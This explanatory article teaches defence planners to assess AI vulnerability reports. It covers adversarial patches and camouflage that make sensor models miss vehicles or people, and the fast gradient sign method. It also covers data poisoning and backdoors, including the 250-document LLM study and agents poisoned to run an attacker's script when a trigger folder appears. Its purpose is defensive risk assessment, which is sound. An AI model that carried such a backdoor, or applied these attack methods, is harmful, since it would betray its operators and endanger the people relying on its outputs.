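# Vulnerability reports on AI systems and their use in military risk assessment

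## What is a vulnerability report on an AI system, and who in defence reads it?

A vulnerability report on an AI system describes a weakness that someone could exploit to make the system fail, mislead its users or leak information. University researchers, software companies, government institutes and military test teams write such reports. Armed forces read them when deciding whether to field a system (give it to units for operational use). Most of the public evidence is American, although British and Australian researchers have added to it.

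Suppose a defence ministry is about to field a model that searches drone video for vehicles, so that analysts need not watch every hour of footage themselves. Shortly before the decision, a staff officer comes across a paper from two Australian universities. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed coloured patterns on paper, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from a drone at 60 metres and from the tenth floor of a building. They then ran the footage through a car detector, which gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. One car scored 0.914 on its own and 0.288 with patterns on the ground around it. Averaged over the footage, scores fell by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. (The paper's text gives 85 per cent as the upper figure,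 but the averages in its table stop at 80.)

The officer now knows that detectors of this kind have a weakness, but cannot tell from the paper whether the ministry should still field its own model.

### Vulnerability, threat and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. A threat is an actor with the ability and the motive to exploit it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in a given use of the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that the AI literature uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although safety and security engineers define each differently. Official usage also varies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up in 2018, used "threat" in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* (2021) to mean an adversary's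 capability paired with a vulnerability.

In the drone case, the vulnerability is the detector's loss of confidence when a car carries the right pattern. The threat would be an opponent who has vehicles to hide, knows roughly which detector is in use, and can fix a sheet the size of an A0 poster to each roof and keep it flat and clean. A state with its own AI laboratories could probably do this, but a militia with a few pickup trucks may have the motive and not know how to compute the pattern.

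Even with the same detector and the same published paper, the risk depends on what the ministry wants the model for. If analysts use it to sort old footage of a border road and also check a sample themselves, a missed lorry does little harm. If a headquarters relies on it alone for warning of an armoured column, a miss could get people killed, and the enemy has far more reason to cause one.

The US standards agency, NIST, defines a risk assessment as a process that uses analyses of threats and vulnerabilities to determine the probability of a harm, its impact and the controls that would reduce it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) declined to recommend how much risk to tolerate, because the answer varies so much between uses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly concluded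 in *Hacking AI* (2020) that using machine learning means accepting new vulnerabilities, which policymakers have to weigh against the benefits in each case.

Khlaaf proposes writing down the operating conditions before assessing anything. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system should behave properly. For the drone model, these would include altitude, camera, terrain, season and types of vehicle. Listing them shows how much the published experiment differs from the planned use. A test on three civilian cars at 60 metres is poor evidence for or against a vulnerability when the model is used on armoured vehicles at 3,000 metres. The risk that remains after protective measures is called the residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it.

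### What a trained model is, and how people attack it

A trained model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers feed it examples with known answers, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the model's answers less wrong. Du and colleagues started from YOLOv3, a public detector that already recognised everyday objects in photographs. They trained it further on 20,306 overhead pictures of cars and kept another 5,078 to check the result. In use, the model normally applies the same fixed numbers to each new picture. Nobody writes a rule for what a car looks like, so when the model misses one, there is no faulty line of code to correct. This is partly why, as CSET warned, developers often cannot patch such weaknesses the way they would patch ordinary software.

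An AI system can be attacked at either stage. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly. An evasion attack alters the input without changing the model, as the printed patterns did.

A detector can miss a vehicle that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). Operators trade one error against the other when they choose the cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a detection. At a cut-off of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 is still detected after a 25 per cent fall, at about 0.68, but is missed after an 80 per cent fall, at 0.18. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would restore the detection, but the detector would also report any shed or hay bale that scores above 0.1 as a vehicle. If a report gives only the fall in confidence, the planner has to work out from the normal score and the cut-off whether the vehicle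 would be missed.

Security engineers usually aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI SECURITY* (2023), an excerpt from their book on attacks against machine learning, describe an eavesdropper who sends a medical AI assistant carefully chosen queries and pieces together a patient's private details, which the model had memorised in training. Integrity means that the output stays correct despite interference, so the vanishing car is a failure of integrity. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describe attackers who provoke false positives to deny users the model's valid answers. If a vehicle detector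 reports tanks in every field, for example, an analyst can no longer use it to find real ones.

A report's threat model is its set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The attacker has full knowledge of the target model in a white-box attack and none in a black-box attack. Du and colleagues assumed full knowledge, which they defended as the worst case for the defender and as realistic where the target comes from open-source software or the enemy can obtain a copy and reverse-engineer it.

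An attacker without such knowledge can build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer, and much of the practical danger to military models depends on it, because their owners keep them secret. Shipp and colleagues, who worked for the US Army, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's AI centre, singled out transfer for that reason. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of patterns on car roofs, uses transfer attacks to test whether a defence is practical, because they are the most practical for an attacker. It tests how robust the defence is with attackers who know about it.

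Evidence on whether attacks transfer between detectors is mixed. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers designed vehicle camouflage against two detectors and then tried it on others. Detection accuracy fell by at least 47.1 per cent. But they worked with edited images, and their physical check used a projector rather than a painted vehicle in a field. Du and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, noted that patterns made to hide people from one version of the YOLO detector did not work well on the next version. It would help the ministry to find out early whether its contractor started from a public model. If so, the white-box results may apply more closely than the programme's secrecy suggests.

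### From spam filters to a national commission

Siva Kumar and Anderson trace research on deceiving machine learning to work on tampered training data in the 1990s and early attempts to evade email spam filters in the 2000s. The modern literature dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make an image model give a wrong label with high confidence. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy set out one of the basic formulations of these "adversarial examples".

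At first, attackers had to alter the pixels of a digital image, which few enemies could do to a drone's video feed. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues then printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that some still fooled a model, though less often. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that works in any scene. By 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had put stickers on stop signs. Two groups designed patterns for overhead imagery in 2018 and 2020 but tested them only on a computer. The Australian experiment was among the first to place such patterns outdoors and film them from above.

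By then, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) had a programme on deception of AI, run by its research agency, DARPA. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart in the intelligence agencies, had one on models with hidden malicious behaviour. In 2020, Shipp and colleagues described a new working group across defence and intelligence. They acknowledged that researchers had shown attacks were viable, but that nobody had properly measured the real-world risk.

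The national commission (NSCAI) was less cautious in its final report of March 2021, which said that the threat was "not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. The report cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning. It also called for dedicated government red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The evidence of actual attacks was commercial, and 28 organisations is a small sample. Even so, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson, the commission's work persuaded Congress to give more money to Pentagon testers who had struggled to get attention.

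### Who writes the reports, and what they want

University groups write most attack papers, and academics advance their careers by publishing new attacks that work. Failed attacks are seldom published, so the published record probably leans towards success. A good paper can still show precisely what happened under stated conditions. Du and colleagues, for instance, also tested random patterns in simulation. In the car park, these cut the scores by 51 per cent on average, compared with 88 per cent for the best computed patterns, so much of the effect may come from covering the roof with anything. Readers should also check whether a second paper reports a new experiment or repeats earlier results. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new simulations of the same attack, but its table of outdoor results reproduces, with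 a citation, the averages from 2021, so the two papers contain only one outdoor trial between them.

A red-team exercise tests something closer to the system that a force would use. The owner commissions it, sets the rules and usually decides who sees the results. The team can discover how weaknesses in the model, the network and the crew combine, which a laboratory study of the model alone will miss. The US National Academies, in a study of AI testing for the Air Force, argued for such teams because an enemy can use camouflage and deception against an AI system even when it has strong cyber defences. If the team finds no weaknesses, that is only weak evidence that the system is secure, since the team may have lacked the time or skill to find them. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) also points out that many models give varying answers to the same input, so one test run can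 mislead and testers need to repeat it.

Companies that release large AI models often publish a system card, a document describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. The company can examine the model's internals, which few outsiders can do, but it also has a product to sell and chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. A system card describes the model as released, before a contractor connects it to military data and software.

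Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models they neither built nor sell, which makes them more independent. But they may need the developer's cooperation to get access, and their governments generally want an AI industry that is both thriving and safe. Official guidance can also involve both public and commercial interests. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote one such document, include staff of NIST and the British institute, an academic, and an employee of Cisco, which sells security products.

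Incident reports are valuable because they record what real attackers did. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from the messages people sent it. Pranksters organised to flood it with racist messages, Tay began to repeat them, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, the company had prepared for abuse by individuals but had not expected a crowd. The incident exposed that gap more convincingly than a laboratory threat model could have. But victims, and armed forces especially, have strong reasons to hide attacks, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often attacks occur.

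Policy studies, such as those from CSET and NSCAI, gather other people's findings for legislators and officials. Their sponsors want a decision, often about funding or organisation, and the studies are useful for seeing what a government might do. They are weak evidence of whether a particular detector will fail, because they rarely include tests of one.

The military programme's own test is the most relevant of all, but it is often classified and is the hardest for outsiders to check. The programme office that pays for it also wants to deliver on time. Some results do become public. Siva Kumar and Anderson repeat an Air Force official's remark that an experimental missile detector was 90 per cent accurate at first but only "maybe about 25 percent" accurate in field testing. It had been trained on missiles at an oblique angle, and the field test included vertical ones. The figures are second-hand.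 The drop happened without any enemy involvement, so a planner who worried only about printed patterns would have missed this larger problem.

### Who reads them

Several people in a defence organisation would read the Australian paper. The programme manager, who has to deliver the drone model on a budget, would ask whether the finding applies to this product, how much a fix would cost and how much delay it would cause. The manager has an incentive to conclude that the finding does not apply, and could easily use the white-box threat model as an excuse.

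A tester will want to reproduce the attack on the ministry's own model, with the ministry's own camera, at the planned altitude. This requires the paper's details more than its conclusions, and Du and colleagues helped by publishing their code. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* (2021), NSCAI judged that the test methods for older military systems could not give enough assurance about AI, and that it is hard to predict where a model's competence ends.

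In the United States, an authorising official decides whether to accept the cybersecurity risk of running a military system. The official needs to know how much risk remains after the contractor's fixes, and whether anyone has tested those fixes against an attacker who knows about them. An attack that uses a printed sheet on a car roof is an awkward case for this official, because the enemy never touches the network.

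The commander receives the system last and has the least time to read. NSCAI framed the commander's problem as the question "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" A commander can't answer that from an average fall in confidence scores, but can use a plainer statement, for example that the model may miss vehicles with patterned sheets on their roofs, so a screen showing no vehicles does not prove the road is empty, and someone should check the video before a convoy moves.

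## How can an enemy make a sensor model misread what it sees?

In an evasion attack, the attacker calculates which changes to the input would make the model more likely to err, then applies them to the image file or to the object the camera will film.

### How many small changes add up

An attacker can reverse the calculation used in training, keeping the model's numbers fixed and working out how to adjust each pixel so that the error grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

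x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered input. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, giving +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 where darkening it does, and 0 where neither changes it. ε (epsilon) is the size of the change, which is the same for every pixel.

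An attacker with a copy of the model runs a picture through it and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The attacker then traces the calculation backwards to get the gradient and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat these steps many times with smaller shifts.

To see why this works, suppose a very simple vehicle detector has 1,000 inputs and multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. A picture of a lorry scores +0.6. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift takes only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 off the score, but 1,000 of them take off 1.0. The score falls to −0.4, so the detector reports no vehicle.

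In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the same shifts would have moved the score by only 0.01. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 inputs, so an attacker can make each change tiny and still move the score a long way. Random noise of the same strength moves the score much less (typically about 0.03 in the example) because most of the shifts cancel out. A detector that works well on grainy video may therefore still fail against a computed pattern no stronger than the grain.

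Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a model that normally misread about 1 per cent of pictures of handwritten digits. The model misread 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The changes were visible, but a person could still read the digits.

The multiplication is exact only for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave nearly linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack still works, but the formula cannot predict how far a real detector's score will fall, so testers have to measure it.

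### From altered pixels to printed patches

A pixel-by-pixel change is calculated for one picture. If a drone moves a metre while filming a lorry, each part of the lorry falls on a different pixel and the changes no longer line up with it.

Distance also removes fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a roof decal two metres wide for a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground. The digital design was 256 dots wide, but the decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the camera's image, so each pixel averages about seven dots in each direction. If neighbouring dots alternate between light and dark, the detector receives grey. Printing also dulls the colours. When the researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the results were about 46 per cent less vivid than those requested.

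Attackers therefore use an adversarial patch, and make its pattern bold enough to show up at a distance. They start with random colours and paste the patch on to the vehicles in a collection of pictures, each time at a slightly different size, angle and brightness. They compute the gradient for the patch's colours alone, adjust the colours, and repeat this thousands of times. The aim is to find

P* = arg min over P of E[ S(x ⊕ t(P)) ]

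where P is the set of colours in the patch, x is a picture from the collection, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the transformed patch into the picture, and S is the model's highest vehicle score for the result. E is the average over all the pictures and transformations, and "arg min" means the choice of P that makes this average lowest. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation.

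Du and colleagues, the Australian team who put patterns on cars, rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees and varied their size, brightness and contrast. They also added penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring dots. They designed separate patches for each location, using 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park. The car park pictures were taken from the same height as the later test. Without similar pictures of the place where the vehicles will stand, an enemy might have to accept a weaker patch.

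Adding more variation to the design process can weaken the attack. When Du and colleagues included simulated rain, snow and fog, the average fall in confidence on the street pictures shrank from 71 to 60 per cent. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a moderate smoothness penalty worked best. It produced a fall of about 80 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without a penalty and 47 per cent with a very strong one, which turned the patch almost a single colour.

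A patch that must work across many pictures is much weaker than one made for a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated aerial pictures. With a separate printable patch for each picture, the model failed to locate the vehicle in all 24. With one printable patch for all vehicles, heights and positions, it failed in 10. The separate patches also erased 26 per cent of the vehicle outside the area they covered, compared with 3 per cent for the general patch. So if a report shows a small patch making a whole vehicle disappear, readers should check whether the researchers made the patch for that one picture.

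The patch position that works best in simulation may not work best outdoors. In Du and colleagues' simulated street scene, strips on the ground around a car worked better than a patch on its roof. Outdoors, the roof patches worked better. Cars kept 20 to 34 per cent of their normal score with a roof patch, and 43 or 75 per cent with strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint move the strips out of line with the car, whereas a roof patch stays with it.

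### Hiding, mislabelling and false alarms

An attacker can hide a vehicle by making the highest vehicle score as low as possible, as in the formula above, or get it mislabelled by raising the score of a chosen wrong label. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which stickers made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle. A tank that the model labels as a lorry still appears on the analyst's screen, but may get much less attention.

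A decoy raises the vehicle score where there is no vehicle. An inflatable tank does this by looking like a tank, so it may fool people too. A printed sheet could in principle fool the model without resembling a tank, but an analyst would dismiss it at a glance. Many such sheets could still use up the analysts' time. Suppose analysts can check 100 alerts an hour and normally receive 40. If the enemy lays out 400 sheets and half of them work, the analysts receive 240 alerts that hour and leave 140 unchecked, some of which may be real vehicles. An enemy who wants to cause false alarms can tolerate a much higher failure rate than one who wants to hide a column, because each failure to hide exposes a vehicle.

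A failed attempt to hide a vehicle can also help the defender. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the model often missed much of a box truck because the truck's roof was plain. Putting a grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 per cent of cases.

### Thermal cameras, radar and radio

A thermal camera records the heat that a surface gives off, which depends on its temperature and on how readily the material radiates. A pattern in coloured ink may therefore be almost invisible to it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a study of thermal patches, divides earlier methods into those that add heat, with light bulbs or heating film, and those that use insulating material. Heated devices need power and careful control, so they are hard to run for long. Sharp patterns also blur in thermal images and drift as temperatures change. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a grid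 of 24 panels meant to avoid these problems. An electric current changes how much heat the panels radiate while their temperature stays the same, so the wearer or vehicle can switch patterns as the surroundings change.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so the colour of a vehicle makes no difference. To change the echo, an enemy has to alter the vehicle's shape or material, add metal reflectors, or transmit false echoes. The enemy needs to calculate both how radio waves bounce off the object and how the model will respond. An enemy faces a similar problem with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhu and colleagues list earlier attacks on lidar that used specially shaped objects or lasers.

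Some military models classify intercepted radio signals, for example by type of transmitter. Here x is a series of measurements at the antenna, and the attacker can broadcast interference that adds to it, much as ε adds to each pixel. But the attacker rarely knows exactly how the interference will line up with the signal at the receiver, so the interference must be designed to work on average over many delays and signal strengths, just as a patch has to work over many angles. If the attacker alters its own transmissions instead, its side must still be able to understand them.

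### Physical trials in 2025 and 2026

The thermal study by Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing is among the most detailed recent trials. They fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat. Each square was six centimetres wide and showed up as a dark patch in thermal images. They used full knowledge of the target model to design the layout of the squares. The target was YOLOv9, a public detector that they had trained further on thermal street scenes. Eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, a third of them showing this coat.

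The detector missed people in the coat in 80 per cent of images indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. It missed 27 and 23 per cent when the squares were in random positions, and 7 and 8 per cent when people wore ordinary clothing. So most of the effect came from the computed layout. But the 6,000 images show the same eight people and come from the same videos, so they are weaker evidence than 6,000 independent trials would be.

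The coat's success rate fell quickly beyond eight metres, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the person in the image. A longer lens would enlarge the person, so a military sight could have a different limit. The rate also dropped to 61 per cent when standing volunteers crossed their arms over the pattern. In weather above about 30°C, the pattern faded because the squares were nearly as warm as the body.

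The coat worked less well on detectors that the researchers had not designed it for. YOLOv8 missed people wearing it 50 per cent of the time, and DINO missed them 19 per cent of the time. A second coat, designed against three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68 and 57 per cent. Keeping the model secret would therefore have protected it only partly against an attacker who prepared for several likely models.

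The aerial results from Shrestha and colleagues were much weaker. They designed their decal against two models, then tested it in simulation on 11, using 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They also tested an ordinary decal of the same size to see how much of the effect came from putting any object on the roof. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each model located without a decal but missed with one.

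| Model | What it does | Used to design the decal? | Computed decal | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | labels each pixel | No | 76.8 | 17.3 |
| SegFormer-B0 | labels each pixel | Yes | 12.7 | 0.1 |
| SegFormer-B2 | labels each pixel | No | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| RetinaNet | draws boxes round objects | Yes | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| YOLOv8n | draws boxes round objects | No | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The decal did the most damage to a model it was not designed for, and almost none to another. It was hardly more effective than an ordinary decal against models that draw boxes, the same kind as the ministry's vehicle detector. A planner who read only the DeepLabv3 result would greatly overestimate the danger to such a detector.

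The researchers then printed decals, put them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match a drone's view. None of the attacks succeeded. The researchers calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which implies 21 trials if they used the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The predicted success rate in simulation was 12.1 per cent. At that rate, all 21 trials would fail about one time in 15, so the experiment does not show the simulation was wrong.

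Studies that cover a whole vehicle with camouflage report higher success rates, but often on very small vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against three families of models, using a 1:18 model car. *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 toy car for its physical test. The projector test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* succeeded 100 per cent of the time, but on model cars in near-darkness. Full-size trials are possible. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tested an Audi covered in printed camouflage against a driving system that combines several cameras, but that system views other cars from road level.

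Full camouflage may work better than a small decal against a sensor looking down from above. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), detectors missed camouflaged vehicles more often from high angles, because the tyres and other uncovered parts were out of view.

Many success rates are uncertain because they come from few trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and the patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. If a patch succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. None of these trials used a military sensor against a military vehicle. Experiments by RAND, a US research institute, and DARPA's SABER programme examine how such attacks perform in more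 realistic conditions.

### Why defences often fail against a new attack

Adversarial training means adding inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered pictures equal weight, and kept computing new alterations as the model changed. The model's error rate against their attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86 to 90 per cent.

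Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of change that the developers included in it. An attacker can choose another kind, such as a larger change, a patch in one place or a different material. The attacker can also get a copy of the defended model and compute a new pattern against it. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, judged adversarial training the most effective defence for image models. They also found that defences designed for fixed attacks often weaken against attackers who adapt, though they did not measure by how much.

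This training can leave even a known attack mostly effective. Zhu and colleagues tried nine defences against their thermal pattern in simulation. The best, adversarial training, cut the attack's success rate only from 86 to 75 per cent. One in ten of the training images contained the attack. They could not simply add many more, because accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 10 per cent when they raised the share of images with randomly placed patches to two in ten. They apparently tested the defences with the pattern they had designed for the undefended detector. An attacker who designed a new pattern for the defended detector would probably do at least as well.

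A defence built for one attack can score well against it but may fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that existing defences could not stop its attack, which uses infrared light just beyond the visible range. The paper also presents a detector built specifically for this attack, which reached an F1-score of up to 99 per cent. (The F1-score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 100 per cent is perfect.) But an attacker who knows about the detector can optimise a new attack with a penalty for any pattern the detector would catch. Before relying on such a score, the ministry's testers should give the red team access to the defence and have them design a new attack against it. The testers should also test any second sensor or human check together with the model, since an enemy may have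 to fool both.

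## What can be planted in a model or stolen from it?

An enemy with access to a model's training data or files can corrupt the model before the armed forces receive it. An enemy who can query the finished model, break into the network that stores it or capture the equipment that carries it may be able to copy it or learn what data it was trained on.

### Who can tamper with a model before delivery

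Few defence contractors train a model from scratch. They usually take a model that another organisation has pretrained on a large, general dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Training produces a file of weights, the adjustable numbers in the model. Different people can interfere at each stage.

| Stage | Who could tamper | How |
|---|---|---|
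| Collecting data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Post false text or pictures where a collector will copy them |
| Labelling and storing data | A contractor's staff, or an intruder on its network | Change labels or add examples |
| Pretraining | The model's publisher | Train hidden behaviour into the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Staff, or a supplier of the smaller collection | Add examples that teach the hidden behaviour |
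| Software libraries and model files | The author of a component, or someone who takes over a download site | Hide malicious code that runs when someone opens the file |
| Fielded system | Whoever maintains or updates it | Swap the model, or corrupt the data used to retrain it |

The cheapest place for an attacker to start is the web data used to train models. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the British, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies. It explains that many large picture collections are lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed website lets the name expire, anybody can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies put the cost of an effective attack at roughly $1,000 in many cases, and at $60 for one collection. Wikipedia publishes copies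 of its content twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and leave editors no time to remove them. By one estimate, an attacker could corrupt up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. These figures come from research into what is possible, not from real attacks.

The publisher of a pretrained model has far more control over the model than someone who posts web pages. A ban on a named publisher, such as the US bar on DeepSeek in defence and intelligence work, may not help if a contractor unknowingly builds on a renamed copy of the publisher's model.

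Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from malicious behaviour in its weights. Malware scanners can look for the code, as they do in other software, but they can't detect the behaviour because the weights are only numbers.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker wants the ministry's drone model to ignore any vehicle with an orange square on its roof. The attacker slips 300 pictures of such vehicles into the training data and labels them as empty road.

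During training, the model can get the 300 pictures "right", and nearly all the others too, if it learns to cancel the vehicle score when a picture contains an orange square. If it ignored vehicles in general, it would fail on thousands of ordinary pictures. Ordinary pictures hardly ever contain an orange square, so training on them does little to undo the square's effect.

The ministry then tests the model on 5,000 new pictures. If none of them shows an orange square, the model scores as well as a clean one. Even if five do and the model misses the vehicle in each, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The testers would have to guess the trigger to find the backdoor with an ordinary accuracy test.

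A trigger can also be much simpler than the printed patterns that Du and colleagues computed. Those patterns exploit a model that the attacker had no part in training. An attacker who poisons a model can train it to respond to a shape that anyone can paint and a distant camera can see.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers were mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

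The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

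Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic gives the trigger as the word SUDO in angle brackets. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

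The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text only slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

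If the ministry used a poisoned model to summarise intelligence reports and it produced gibberish, the analyst would see at once that something was wrong. An enemy would gain more from a fluent summary that left out one fact, but the study does not show that 250 documents could make a model do that. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. ExecutiveGov, a trade site for US government contractors, wrote that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights.

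The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reach the training data. Companies filter what they collect from the web, and if one planted page in 20 survived, the attacker would need to plant about 5,000. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives, and concludes that attackers could get poisoned text into training data through public comment sections. Anthropic argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need.

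### Backdoors that do harm

Souly and colleagues produced a more harmful backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data. A model with 8 billion weights normally refused dangerous requests but answered them when they ended with the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could corrupt an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a request mentioned a folder whose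 path included the name "anthropic". Such a trigger turns up naturally on the target's own computers. A military equivalent might be a folder named after a unit or a weapons programme.

The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. If every try had the same chance of success, the largest agent's chance would be about 8 per cent per try. An agent in daily use would get many tries, so this is still a serious weakness. On general ability tests the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

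This attack needed far more text than the gibberish did. It used about half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. In a single training run, that agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent for the agent trained on half a million. A planner should therefore not assume that 250 web pages are enough to make an agent do something dangerous.

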